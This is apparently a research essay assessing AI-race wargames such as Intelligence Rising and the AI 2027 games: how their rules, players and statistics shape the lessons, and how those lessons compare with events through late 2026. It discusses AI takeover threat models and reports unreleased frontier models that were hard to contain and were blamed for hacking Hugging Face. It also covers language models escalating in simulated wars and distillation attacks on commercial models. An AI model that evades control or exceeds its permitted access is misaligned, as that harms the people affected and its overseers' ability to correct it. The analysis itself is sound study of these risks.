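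Contrary Research gives the job to an AI, which processes all five teams' actions together, updates the world and sends each team private feedback. An AI game master isn't rushed in the same way, and organisers could ask it to rule on the same actions a hundred times. If a blockade led to war in 90 of those rulings, the result wouldn't be an accident of one ruling, but it could still reflect a bias in the AI, which may have learned what an AI race looks like partly from reading *AI 2027*. AI judges also make basic errors. In the simulation with four AI companies, older models struggled with the arithmetic needed to enforce resource limits, and the researchers had to replace them with newer ones.

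### What survives a change of rules

The main argument for fixed rules is that outsiders can object to an assumption, such as the separate safety rolls, and calculate what would change without it, which they can't do with a facilitator's private view of the world. Fixed rules also made patterns easier to find than in the free-form games, although the rules themselves may have produced some of those patterns. When players faced too many research options, they often chose at random or settled for something good enough. Avin and colleagues thought the game partly caused this, but that it might also happen in real organisations if AI speeds up research.

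Rules also don't fully determine what people do. Some players worked around the research system by inventing products and founding new organisations. The Chinese government and company teams usually planned together, though nobody told them to. Players resisted a future the facilitators considered plausible, in which one company becomes rich enough to control what happens next. But instructions can also prompt inventiveness. In the free-form games, organisers suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening.

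A result deserves more weight if it also appears in games whose rules don't encourage it in the same way. Players' continued pursuit of more capable AI holds up fairly well by this standard. In almost all of the early structured games, players put all the resources they could into research, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous. The rules of Intelligence Rising encourage this, because teams have to assign all their talent every turn and can win by finishing first. Players also race in the AI Futures Project's games, which don't offer a win for finishing first.

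Late attempts at agreement also recur, both in games that cover about a year and in games that cover a decade. These attempts fail for partly different reasons, so a single rule is less likely to be responsible. Rivalry between the United States and China also dominated the Warsaw game described in *AGI animals wargame*, but that game borrowed its structure, so it is closer to a variation than to an independent test.

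The simulation with AI models produced many of the same patterns as Intelligence Rising, according to its researchers, including companies dividing into national blocs, governments constantly catching up, and supply problems slowing AI without stopping it. This offers less support than it first seems to, because most of these patterns closely reflect the simulation's own rules. Each company's values are tied to those of its home country, which encourages national blocs. The two countries don't choose actions, and a jury updates their values only at the end of each year, so they can hardly avoid lagging behind. A disrupted supply chain makes computing power more expensive but still available. The companies also can't sign a binding agreement, and the list of actions doesn't include safety research. The researchers want to add verifiable commitments later. If companies still raced when they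 could sign a treaty, that would be better evidence.

All these games share a more basic assumption, that AI will advance quickly while the United States and China compete for the lead. Racing and late diplomacy have recurred under different victory conditions, timescales and methods of adjudication, but only in games that make this assumption.

### Separating the rules from the players

To find out how much a rule contributes to a game's lessons, organisers would have to change that rule and keep everything else the same. They would give every group the same briefing and opening, and randomly assign which version of the rule each group played with. Before anyone rolled a die, each team would write down whether it was deploying its AI and how much it had spent on safety. Judges who didn't know which version a group was using could decide the outcomes of free-form actions.

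Organisers could use the written decisions to calculate how much a rule affects the outcome, though nobody seems to have published this calculation for these games. Suppose one set of groups plays with a separate safety roll for each system, and typically two teams deploy systems that each have a 50% chance of being safe. The chance of a safe ending is 25%, because both rolls must succeed. Applying a single shared roll to the same decisions raises that chance to 50%, so the rule alone accounts for the difference of 25 percentage points.

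Another set of groups would know from the start that there was only one shared roll. They might take less care, because deploying second would no longer add to the danger. If their systems then had only a 40% chance of being safe, 40% of their games would end safely. That is 10 points lower than the calculated 50%, and the difference would come from how the players responded to the rule. These figures are invented, but any game with recorded decisions and published odds could produce real ones.

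The same method would work for victory conditions. Organizers could tell half the groups to play to win and the other half to play their actors as realistically as possible. If teams held back a dangerous system only when there was nothing to win, the best-known result of Intelligence Rising would be mostly an effect of playing to win. The result would be a more serious warning about companies if teams went ahead with the system under both instructions.

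According to CSER, Intelligence Rising has five versions for different audiences, including an online role-play and an educational board game. Comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of any one rule, because the players and much of the design also differ. Online and in-person play make a cleaner comparison, since the core rules stayed the same. Players in the same room were more engaged and more creative, but the facilitators saw no direct effect on the stories. At least for this game, the medium seems to matter less than the rules.

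In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the AI Futures Project describes its plan for an online version where AI models could play the other characters, and hopes that millions of people will eventually try it. The organisers could give thousands of players the same opening and change one rule at a time. But the rivals' behaviour would then depend on how an AI model portrays a Chinese leader or a company head, so the organisers would need some games with human rivals for comparison. They would also have to publish the rules so that outsiders could see what had changed between versions.

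## Would other players, or more runs, have given other results?

Even a careful experiment on the rules would show only how the rules affect the kind of people who take part. Most players in the AI exercises came from Europe or North America, and many were already worried about AI. Of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and only one in Asia (Singapore). New groups heard about the game by word of mouth, so they tended to know people who had already played it.

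Players' backgrounds affected what they did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that people with technical training often concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business focused more on governance and markets. The facilitators also saw more last-minute negotiations between governments when they judged that players were portraying the American and Chinese leaders realistically.

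An unusual group of players can make a result more convincing. No team in the 43 games held back a finished system, even though people who worry about AI should be more willing than most to wait. Less worried players would probably have gone ahead at least as often. The early pauses are less convincing evidence, because less worried players would probably have agreed to fewer of them.

### A careful China

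The facilitators describe the Chinese government in their games as typically more responsible and predictable than the American one. The teams playing China invested in safety and raised the subject with American companies. An agreement with China would look more promising if its real leaders behaved this way, but the people playing them were mostly Europeans and Americans.

The players' worries about AI can't explain the whole difference in how careful the American and Chinese teams were, because both teams came from the same groups of players. The rules explain some of it, because only the American team faced an election every second turn and extra dice rolls if it tried to take over a company.

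The players' knowledge may explain more of it. A Western player knows that Congress, donors and opinion polls distract an American president, and can act that out. The same player may know little about rivalries inside the Chinese Communist Party, and so may portray China as pursuing one sensible aim for eight years. The facilitators found that many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles. They also doubt that confident portrayals are necessarily accurate.

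Westerners can also imagine a very different China. At the Ottawa workshop, nobody named a benefit of Chinese control over superintelligence. That discussion was about living under Chinese dominance, not safety research, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a player who shared the Ottawa participants' fears might have portrayed a much more threatening Chinese government.

Organisers could test this by asking former Chinese officials, or specialists on Chinese politics, to play the Chinese team in half of the games. If the gap disappeared in those games, the usual players' beliefs would be responsible. Organisers could also drop the American elections from some games to see whether the election rule causes the gap. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. For now, China's caution in the games is better evidence of what Western players believe about the Chinese government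 than of what that government would do.

### What six runs, or 43, can show

If six committees face the same crisis and all make the same choice, more than a third of committees could still choose differently. Even if only 61% of committees would make that choice, all six would make it about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05), so 61% is the lower bound at the conventional 95% confidence level.

The same method gives an upper bound for something that never happened in the games. If 7% of teams were willing to hold back a finished system, we would still see no case in 43 games roughly 5% of the time, so the upper bound is about 7%. It should be slightly higher, because the facilitators put the choice to the deploying team in almost every game, but not all.

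The table applies both ideas to series of different lengths. It assumes that the runs are independent and that the groups are a random sample of the groups we want to know about.

| Series | Runs | If every run had the same result, the true rate is at least | Chance of never seeing something that 10% of groups would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal China | 1 | 5% | 90% |
| European cabinets | 3 | 37% | 73% |
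| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 47% | 66% |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 61% | 53% |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 74% | 35% |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | 93% | 1% |

The last column matters because rare choices can be the most dangerous. If one committee in ten would recommend a military strike, six runs would more likely than not include no such committee.

Comparing two policies takes many more runs. Suppose a policy raises the share of good endings from 30% to 60%, a very large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, organisers would need about 42 runs with the policy and 42 without it. Those 84 runs are nearly twice as many as the three facilitators of Intelligence Rising led in four years. Detecting a smaller effect would take hundreds of runs.

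These calculations also assume that the organisers decided beforehand what to look for. If they read the notes first and then report whatever came up in every run, some of those topics will have come up every time by luck. For example, if there are 20 topics that each have a 70% chance of being raised by a committee, each has a 12% chance of coming up in all six runs, so on average two or three of the 20 will look like topics that every committee raises. Organisers can avoid this by listing the topics in advance, or by looking for the same topics in a new set of runs.

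### Forty-three games, three facilitators

The games of Intelligence Rising weren't independent of each other, because the same three facilitators led them all. A facilitator who describes the risks of deployment in a certain way will probably do so again in the next game, so a result in one game makes a similar result in another more likely.

A standard formula estimates the number of independent games by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of games per facilitator and r measures how similar two games with the same facilitator tend to be, from 0 (no more than any other two) to 1 (identical). With 43 games, about 14 per facilitator and an invented r of 0.2, the games give about as much information as 12 independent ones. The upper bound on holding back then rises from 7% to about 22%. If the facilitator determined the result, there would in effect be only three games,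 and the bound would be 63%.

No formula can correct for how the players were chosen. A random sample would give every relevant group, such as every plausible American cabinet, a known chance of being in the study. The groups here took part because they had heard of the game and wanted to play. RAND recruits officials more deliberately, but its invitations also favoured people with an interest in AI. Another hundred games with similar players would narrow the statistical uncertainty but leave this bias unchanged.

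The facilitators also designed the game and wrote the study. If a facilitator expects races to end in war, that belief can influence the rules, the ruling on whether a blockade leads to fighting, and which games the facilitator later remembers as typical. These effects all push in the same direction, so running more games doesn't cancel them out. The facilitators are also similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they would like other teams to develop their own games and compare lessons.

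Having different people record and classify each team's decisions would help, even without more games. An outsider could record the decisions during play, and two readers who weren't there could classify them independently. Where the readers disagreed, the result would depend on interpretation.

### Playing with nothing at stake

Political scientists have studied these problems mostly in games about war. They ask whether wargames have "ecological validity", meaning that people behave in the test much as they would in the real situation. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues argue that wargames have more ecological validity than other research methods. Tecott (2022) lists their four reasons in *Article Review 157*: games immerse players more deeply than a questionnaire does, some players resemble real decision-makers, players have to deal with one another as real officials do, and they face the consequences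 of their choices.

The AI exercises seldom offer all four. RAND's committees often include officials, but their decisions don't change the second turn. In Intelligence Rising, players face the consequences of their decisions, but few have held a job like the one they are playing. The AI Futures Project probably comes closest, because congressional staffers and AI researchers have played in its games, where decisions also have consequences.

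Tecott accepts that wargames may be more realistic than surveys but doubts that they are realistic enough. She considers it a leap to assume that players think as leaders would under the stress of facing destroyed cities and millions of deaths. An official in Robot Insurgency knows that nobody in Los Angeles has died and that the meeting will end after two hours. This could make the official bolder, since a mistaken shutdown would do no real harm, or calmer and more willing to hear objections than a frightened, exhausted cabinet would be.

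Tecott raises other objections that apply directly to AI. Players might have behaved differently if a different story had led to the crisis. An adversary's thinking is also hard to represent, as the careful China illustrates. Adjudicators may also steer a game towards the lesson they want to teach, so she suggests studying how research games should differ from teaching games.

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues think wargames are best at explaining why something happened. Tecott argues that they can also help with prediction, because someone who understands the causes of a decision should be better at predicting it, at least in terms of probabilities. She thinks a well-designed experiment with many runs could change our estimate of how likely one thing is to lead to another. The AI exercises have too few comparable runs for this, so at present they are more useful for suggesting explanations. Tecott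 also advises researchers to use wargames only where real data are scarce, as they are for AGI.

### What hundreds of players revealed

Larger experiments exist, but they are about nuclear weapons. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on twelve rounds of the same game, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a fictional state whose equally strong neighbour had seized a border region. The researchers randomly decided whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disable the neighbour's nuclear command system, and whether the neighbour had one that could disable the team's.

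Vulnerability mostly made teams more cautious, although many scholars had expected vulnerable teams to strike first out of fear. Some vulnerable teams did automate their nuclear forces or let lower-ranking commanders launch them. Overconfidence seemed more dangerous than fear. In a second, more severe crisis, 21% of teams that had the cyber weapon and no vulnerability of their own used nuclear weapons, compared with 11% of teams that had both and none of the teams without the weapon.

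Overall, 9% of teams used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, and none did in the first. At that 9% rate, a series of six runs would have had a 57% chance of showing no nuclear use. Only about ten of the 115 teams used nuclear weapons, so the exact percentages in the comparison are uncertain.

The players also brought their own beliefs to the game. Some teams learned from the briefing that they had no access to the neighbour's nuclear command system, yet in the second crisis more than 30% of them planned a cyberattack on it. Players in an AI exercise may similarly act on what they already think about China or AI, regardless of the briefing. Groups can restrain individuals, too. One player reported that their team had removed them as head of state for wanting to use nuclear weapons.

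About 71% of the players were American, although rounds also took place in Thailand, Norway and Argentina. Schneider and colleagues leave the effects of culture and expertise on the results to later research.

*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) provides some evidence on expertise. It analyses 425 online games, each with three players. Some of the players were recruited through a university laboratory and an online marketplace for small jobs. Two of the three fictional countries had nuclear weapons. In 216 games, those two also had "tailored" weapons, which either did less damage or only disabled infrastructure.

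Whether players had a degree, knew about nuclear issues or had worked in national security made little difference to whether anyone used a nuclear weapon. However, each additional player with a national security background was associated with about 40% higher odds that someone would use the most destructive type. The small differences overall are mildly reassuring for exercises with few officials, but people who report some professional experience are not the same as serving ministers.

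The study also shows how hard it is to measure a small effect. The tailored weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by 2%, but given the published margin of error, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of a third to an increase of more than half. When Reddie and Goldblum surveyed people about similar situations, the tailored weapons seemed to encourage escalation more clearly than in the game, so survey answers are not a safe substitute for watching people play.

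The difference in results between the two nuclear games is larger than any difference between players within either game. By the regression figures, someone used a nuclear weapon in roughly 70% of the online games, compared with 9% of teams in the cabinet game's worse crisis. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the online players had live opponents and five rounds. The online players were also strangers competing for points on a map of coloured hexagons, while the cabinets discussed a believable invasion, face to face in most rounds.

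RAND saw something similar in the 1950s, when its mathematicians and its social scientists each built a Cold War game. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) attributes the difference mainly to the social scientists' game, which was realistic enough to engage players' emotions, rather than to the mathematicians' temperament. If that is right, recruiting better players for an AI exercise may matter less than making players feel what is at stake.

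### AI models as players

Researchers can get more runs quickly by having AI models play. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced Snow Globe, a program in which language models can write the scenario, play the roles and adjudicate. Players can propose anything, as in a tabletop exercise, whereas earlier programs mostly limited them to a fixed list. Snow Globe took less than a minute to run one exercise that takes a small group of people at least twenty minutes.

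Hogan and Brennen ran a wargame about a dispute between two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia. They told each leader either to avoid war at all costs (a "dove") or to pursue national aims even if that meant war (a "hawk"). Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 of 20 with one of each, and 14 of 20 with two hawks.

The models evidently followed their instructions, which role-play requires, but we can't infer from this how often real hawks would fight. Hogan and Brennen caution against putting much trust in the raw probabilities. More runs would measure the model's behavior more precisely without bringing it closer to that of real leaders. Suppose real leaders would go to war in 40% of such crises and the model does so in 70%. After 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's rate would be about 46% to 88%. After 2,000 runs, it would be about 68% to 72%,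 still well above 40%.

Researchers therefore need to compare models with people in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did this with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The players advised the US President during a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait, where small Chinese militia boats faced an American carrier group. They first recommended when to open fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and they had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

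GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, with 80 simulated games for each set-up. One model wrote the whole discussion of a six-person team and then chose from the same 21 actions. The researchers compared how often the models and the experts chose each action. They found no statistically significant difference for 16 actions with GPT-3.5, 10 with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-4o, but with 48 human teams they could have missed moderate differences.

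Some of the differences were important. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon, though only to pick targets. When the researchers added the President's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at the Chinese boats.

The simulated discussions were worse than the decisions. The imaginary advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions emphasised that they had to discuss their differences. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. If an organiser had replaced Western players with Chinese officials simulated in this way, the results might have been the same.

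Hogan and Brennen point out that personality did matter in their own game. This is compatible with Lamparth and colleagues' result, because Hogan and Brennen's instructions stated each leader's goal, including whether war was acceptable, while Lamparth and colleagues described people and left the models to work out how such people would act. An AI exercise needs models that can work this out, because nobody knows a Chinese leader's exact priorities on AI, and telling a model what they are would decide much of the result in advance.

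Other early experiments found that models tended to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises one in which five models each played eight countries over two simulated weeks, choosing from 27 actions. The models escalated from every starting point, including a peaceful one, and in no predictable pattern. An AI exercise with such players would probably have produced an arms race whatever its rules.

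All these results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were far weaker than today's. Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to hold better discussions, but were less sure that the unpredictable strategic preferences would go away.

Newer studies use the leading models of their time. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that such models reasoned in sophisticated ways in simulated nuclear crises, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) measures their tendencies in scenarios that include escalation and arms control. Better reasoning makes a model a more challenging opponent, but it may not make the model act more like a person, since it could still lack the fear, pride or fatigue that affects a president's choices. No published study seems to have compared current models with people in an exercise about AGI.

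Organisers can still use AI players without assuming that they behave like people. They could run a game a thousand times with models to find out which rules change the ending most, then test only those rules with human groups. They could also have each human group play the American government against the same AI-run China, since Snow Globe allows any mix of human and AI players. Differences between groups would then no longer come from who was playing China.

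Such a rival would need checking too, because AI players, like human ones, can produce a surprisingly responsible China. In the simulation of four AI companies, DeepSeek's model kept making its company more open and more democratic than its assigned values suggested. The researchers don't know why, but they suspect that the set-up may encourage good behaviour, or that China may benefit if the Americans slow down to work on safety.

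## Have real events matched what happened in the games?

Exercises set in the near future can also be checked against what has happened since. Intelligence Rising, the AI 2027 games and the story written alongside those games describe enough of the years up to December 2026 to allow this. RAND's organisers chose their crises as starting points for discussion, not as forecasts.

In the table, "matched" means events up to early December 2026 fit the pattern. "Too early" means the decisive situation hasn't come up yet, or outsiders couldn't tell if it had.

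| Pattern in the games or the story | Events so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances faster than the designers of Intelligence Rising expected | It did | Matched |
| AI keeps to the *AI 2027* timetable | Slower until August 2026, possibly ahead by November | Too early |
| A few companies control the most advanced AI | Anthropic and OpenAI have models far stronger than any they have released | Matched |
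| Those companies are established technology giants | Both began as start-ups | Not matched |
| One American company leads by three to nine months | The leaders were at most two months apart | Not matched |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August | Not matched |
| Companies urge caution while building stronger AI | Leading figures at OpenAI and Anthropic called for limits or a slower pace | Matched |
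| No company holds back a finished system | Companies withhold models from the public but use them internally | Too early |
| Rivals steal model weights | Chinese firms copied models through their answers | Too early |
| China can't get a pause that only it wants | China has far less computing power, but has not visibly pressed for a pause | Too early |
| US–China agreements come late and fail | The two countries agreed to talk | Too early |

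### The pace of progress

The designers of Intelligence Rising thought the game's sped-up AI progress proved fairly accurate, but this is their impression rather than a score. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't foresee ChatGPT specifically, although the game did include sudden booms in AI products.

*AI 2027* is easier to check because it makes numerical predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found in February that progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace. In mid-2025, the best score on a well-known programming test was 74.5%, compared with 85% in the story. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

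The 65% is an average that gives each category of prediction equal weight. The graders chose this method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) raised the figure to about 75% in a note added in July, and the AI Futures Project put it at 70 to 90% in August. One of the graders wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that the leading company's valuation, which had lagged behind the story, had about caught up.

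But in November METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put real events five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect that sometime in 2027 AI will do AI research better than a team of the best human researchers working without it.

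The new estimate is based on one company and is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If AI's share of the acceleration is the same at the low end of that range, the factor due to AI is only about 1.2, and reality may not be ahead of the story.

The gradings come from people who helped write the story. An independent project, *AI 2027 Tracker*, gives each prediction a status and lists the evidence for and against it, though it uses the AI Futures Project's gradings as one of its reference points. When the writers published *AI 2027*, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later, so progress a little slower than in the story was roughly what they expected.

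These grades are also weak evidence about the games. The predictions of revenue and test scores probably came from extending trends, since players arguing over a treaty have little reason to calculate either. The games more likely influenced the predictions about how companies and governments behave, which are harder to grade.

### Who leads

The company teams in Intelligence Rising represented established giants, not start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubted that start-ups could keep competing without larger partners. By then, OpenAI had partnered with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Alphabet and Amazon. As in the game, the cost of computing power has concentrated AI in a few companies, but the real ones include OpenAI and Anthropic.

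Players acting as a tech giant may feel less pressure to release a model than the leaders of OpenAI or Anthropic do, which could affect how a race plays out. Microsoft and Alphabet earn money from many other products, while a company that mainly sells AI loses far more if it stops.

The February grading also put the leading American companies closer together than *AI 2027* did, at zero to two months apart rather than three to nine. The standard game may therefore make slowing down alone look easier than it is.

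The story was roughly right about how far behind China would be, but not about how China would react. In the story, Chinese companies are about six months behind American ones in mid-2026, when the Communist Party merges the Chinese AI projects and makes computing power a priority. In August, the AI Futures Project measured a gap of about seven months on a combined index of AI tests. A forum copy of the project's update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gives four months but argues this is probably too low, since no Chinese model seemed to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The forecasters saw no sign of the merger, although they admit they aren't experts on China.

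### Stronger models, kept inside

No team in the 43 games held back a finished system, but Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be doing so in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. In internal tests, the models were difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

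A company that withholds its best product gives up revenue, which the teams in the game were unwilling to do. But this is only a partial counterexample, because the companies still use the models themselves. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. According to Mills, unreleased models were also responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A model can evidently cause harm without being released. As an Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An unreleased model can also help build its successor, so withholding it from the public doesn't necessarily slow the race.

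The models also don't yet surpass people in virtually every field, as those in the game's last turn did. The companies may therefore be more like the players who agreed to pause early, when they had less to give up by stopping. But those players stopped together, and Anthropic and OpenAI have no public agreement to do so.

Delaying training is closer to real restraint than delaying a release. Anthropic says it postponed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security, and that it may slow down or hold back again. OpenAI says its new safety requirements could slow releases. Neither company has promised to stop, and employees told Mills they fear executives will put profits first. The proper test of the game's prediction will come when a company has a finished system it can't trust and a rival is about to launch its own.

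Another pattern from the games already matches real events well. Companies in Intelligence Rising told governments that AI was dangerous while putting most of their own research into making it more capable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits, and Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that AI was developing too fast to keep safe. Both companies kept building stronger models. Outsiders can't see how either company divides its research budget, so they can compare what the companies say and build with what happened in the game, but not what they spend on safety.

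### Copying without stealing the weights

Theft of weights or research secrets was one of the most common events in Intelligence Rising. The nearest public counterpart is distillation, in which a developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six China-based firms of using distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted seven such labs, which used fake accounts and proxy networks. Alibaba alone obtained 151 million training queries, according to a Tom's Hardware headline.

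The players were right that rivals would try hard to copy American AI. But distillation, unlike theft of the weights, produces a different model that imitates the original's answers and may not share its aims. A distilled model should therefore get its own safety roll in the game.

There seems to be no public case of a rival stealing a leading model's weights. A theft may still have happened, since both the thief and the victim may prefer to keep quiet. It is also too early to judge *AI 2027* on this point, because the original game only requires the theft to have happened by April 2027.

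Real AI companies may be easier to steal from than OpenBrain, the company in the story. By mid-2026 in the story, OpenBrain has reached the third level of a RAND security scale, which means it is protected against criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports assessments that place OpenAI and Anthropic below that level. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method, and maybe the weights too.

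### China's leverage and the September talks

China never got the pause it wanted in the Optimal China game, partly because it had so little computing power to bargain with. That shortage looks realistic. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that China had roughly 12% of the world's computing power for AI, although the forecasters weren't confident of the figure.

The bargaining example from the Plan A and Optimal China games shows why the gap matters. If racing would leave the United States with 80% of the world's power, it should accept an even split once it puts the risk of an AI takeover above 37.5%. If racing would leave it with 90%, the threshold rises to about 44% (0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.5). The weaker China is, the higher the American government's estimate of the risk has to be before it wants a deal.

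Chip smuggling may reduce the gap, but as Kokotajlo warned, it also makes a deal harder to verify. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises November reports that Nvidia chips not approved for export to China had turned up in at least two Chinese data centres, and that Nvidia had stopped shipping AI chips to four Southeast Asian countries.

China does not appear to have publicly demanded a pause, so nobody knows how the United States would respond. But during Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The next round of talks was due in November.

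The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and the Chinese statement uses the term "AI", so the name doesn't mean the two sides are negotiating over AI smarter than humans.

The incident channel resembles the back channel that players wanted in RAND's Robot Insurgency. It could help in an emergency, but the announced commitments don't include inspections or limits on AI. How much time the negotiators have depends on how fast AI advances. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the negotiators have about as long as players in the AI 2027 games, who almost never reached an agreement in time.

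Intelligence Rising also suggested that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president would damage trust between states. That change happened in January 2025, six months after the last of the 43 games. The September agreement shows that the two countries can still make new commitments after such a change. It is weaker evidence about whether older agreements would survive, which was the main concern in the games.

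### Why a correct forecast can carry a wrong lesson

A match is better evidence for a game if the event would have been unlikely had the game's picture of the world been wrong. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the picture is sound. If companies have a 90% chance of racing when it is sound and an 80% chance when it isn't, seeing them race raises our confidence only to 53% (0.45 ÷ 0.85). If the 80% were 20%, our confidence would rise to 82% (0.45 ÷ 0.55). Most of the matches here are like the first case, because companies were already competing and AI was already concentrated in a few firms when the facilitators wrote down their lessons in 2024.

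Even a surprising match between a game and real events would mainly support the game's account of what people do. A policy lesson is about what would have happened if they had done something else. For example, two games could both show companies always racing but differ on what a pause would do. In one, a pause would give researchers time to make AI safe. In the other, a secret project would overtake everyone who paused, and its AI would be no safer. A real race would fit both games equally well, so it wouldn't help in deciding whether to pause.

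Someone who saw the thefts in Intelligence Rising might reasonably have told companies to guard their weights. Rivals did copy American models, but better protection for the weights would not have stopped this distillation, which required only access to the models' answers. To prevent it, companies would have had to detect fake accounts and limit suspicious use.

A wrong forecast doesn't refute a lesson either. If companies improve their security because of warnings from the games, and nobody steals their model weights, the forecast of theft will have been wrong because they took the advice.
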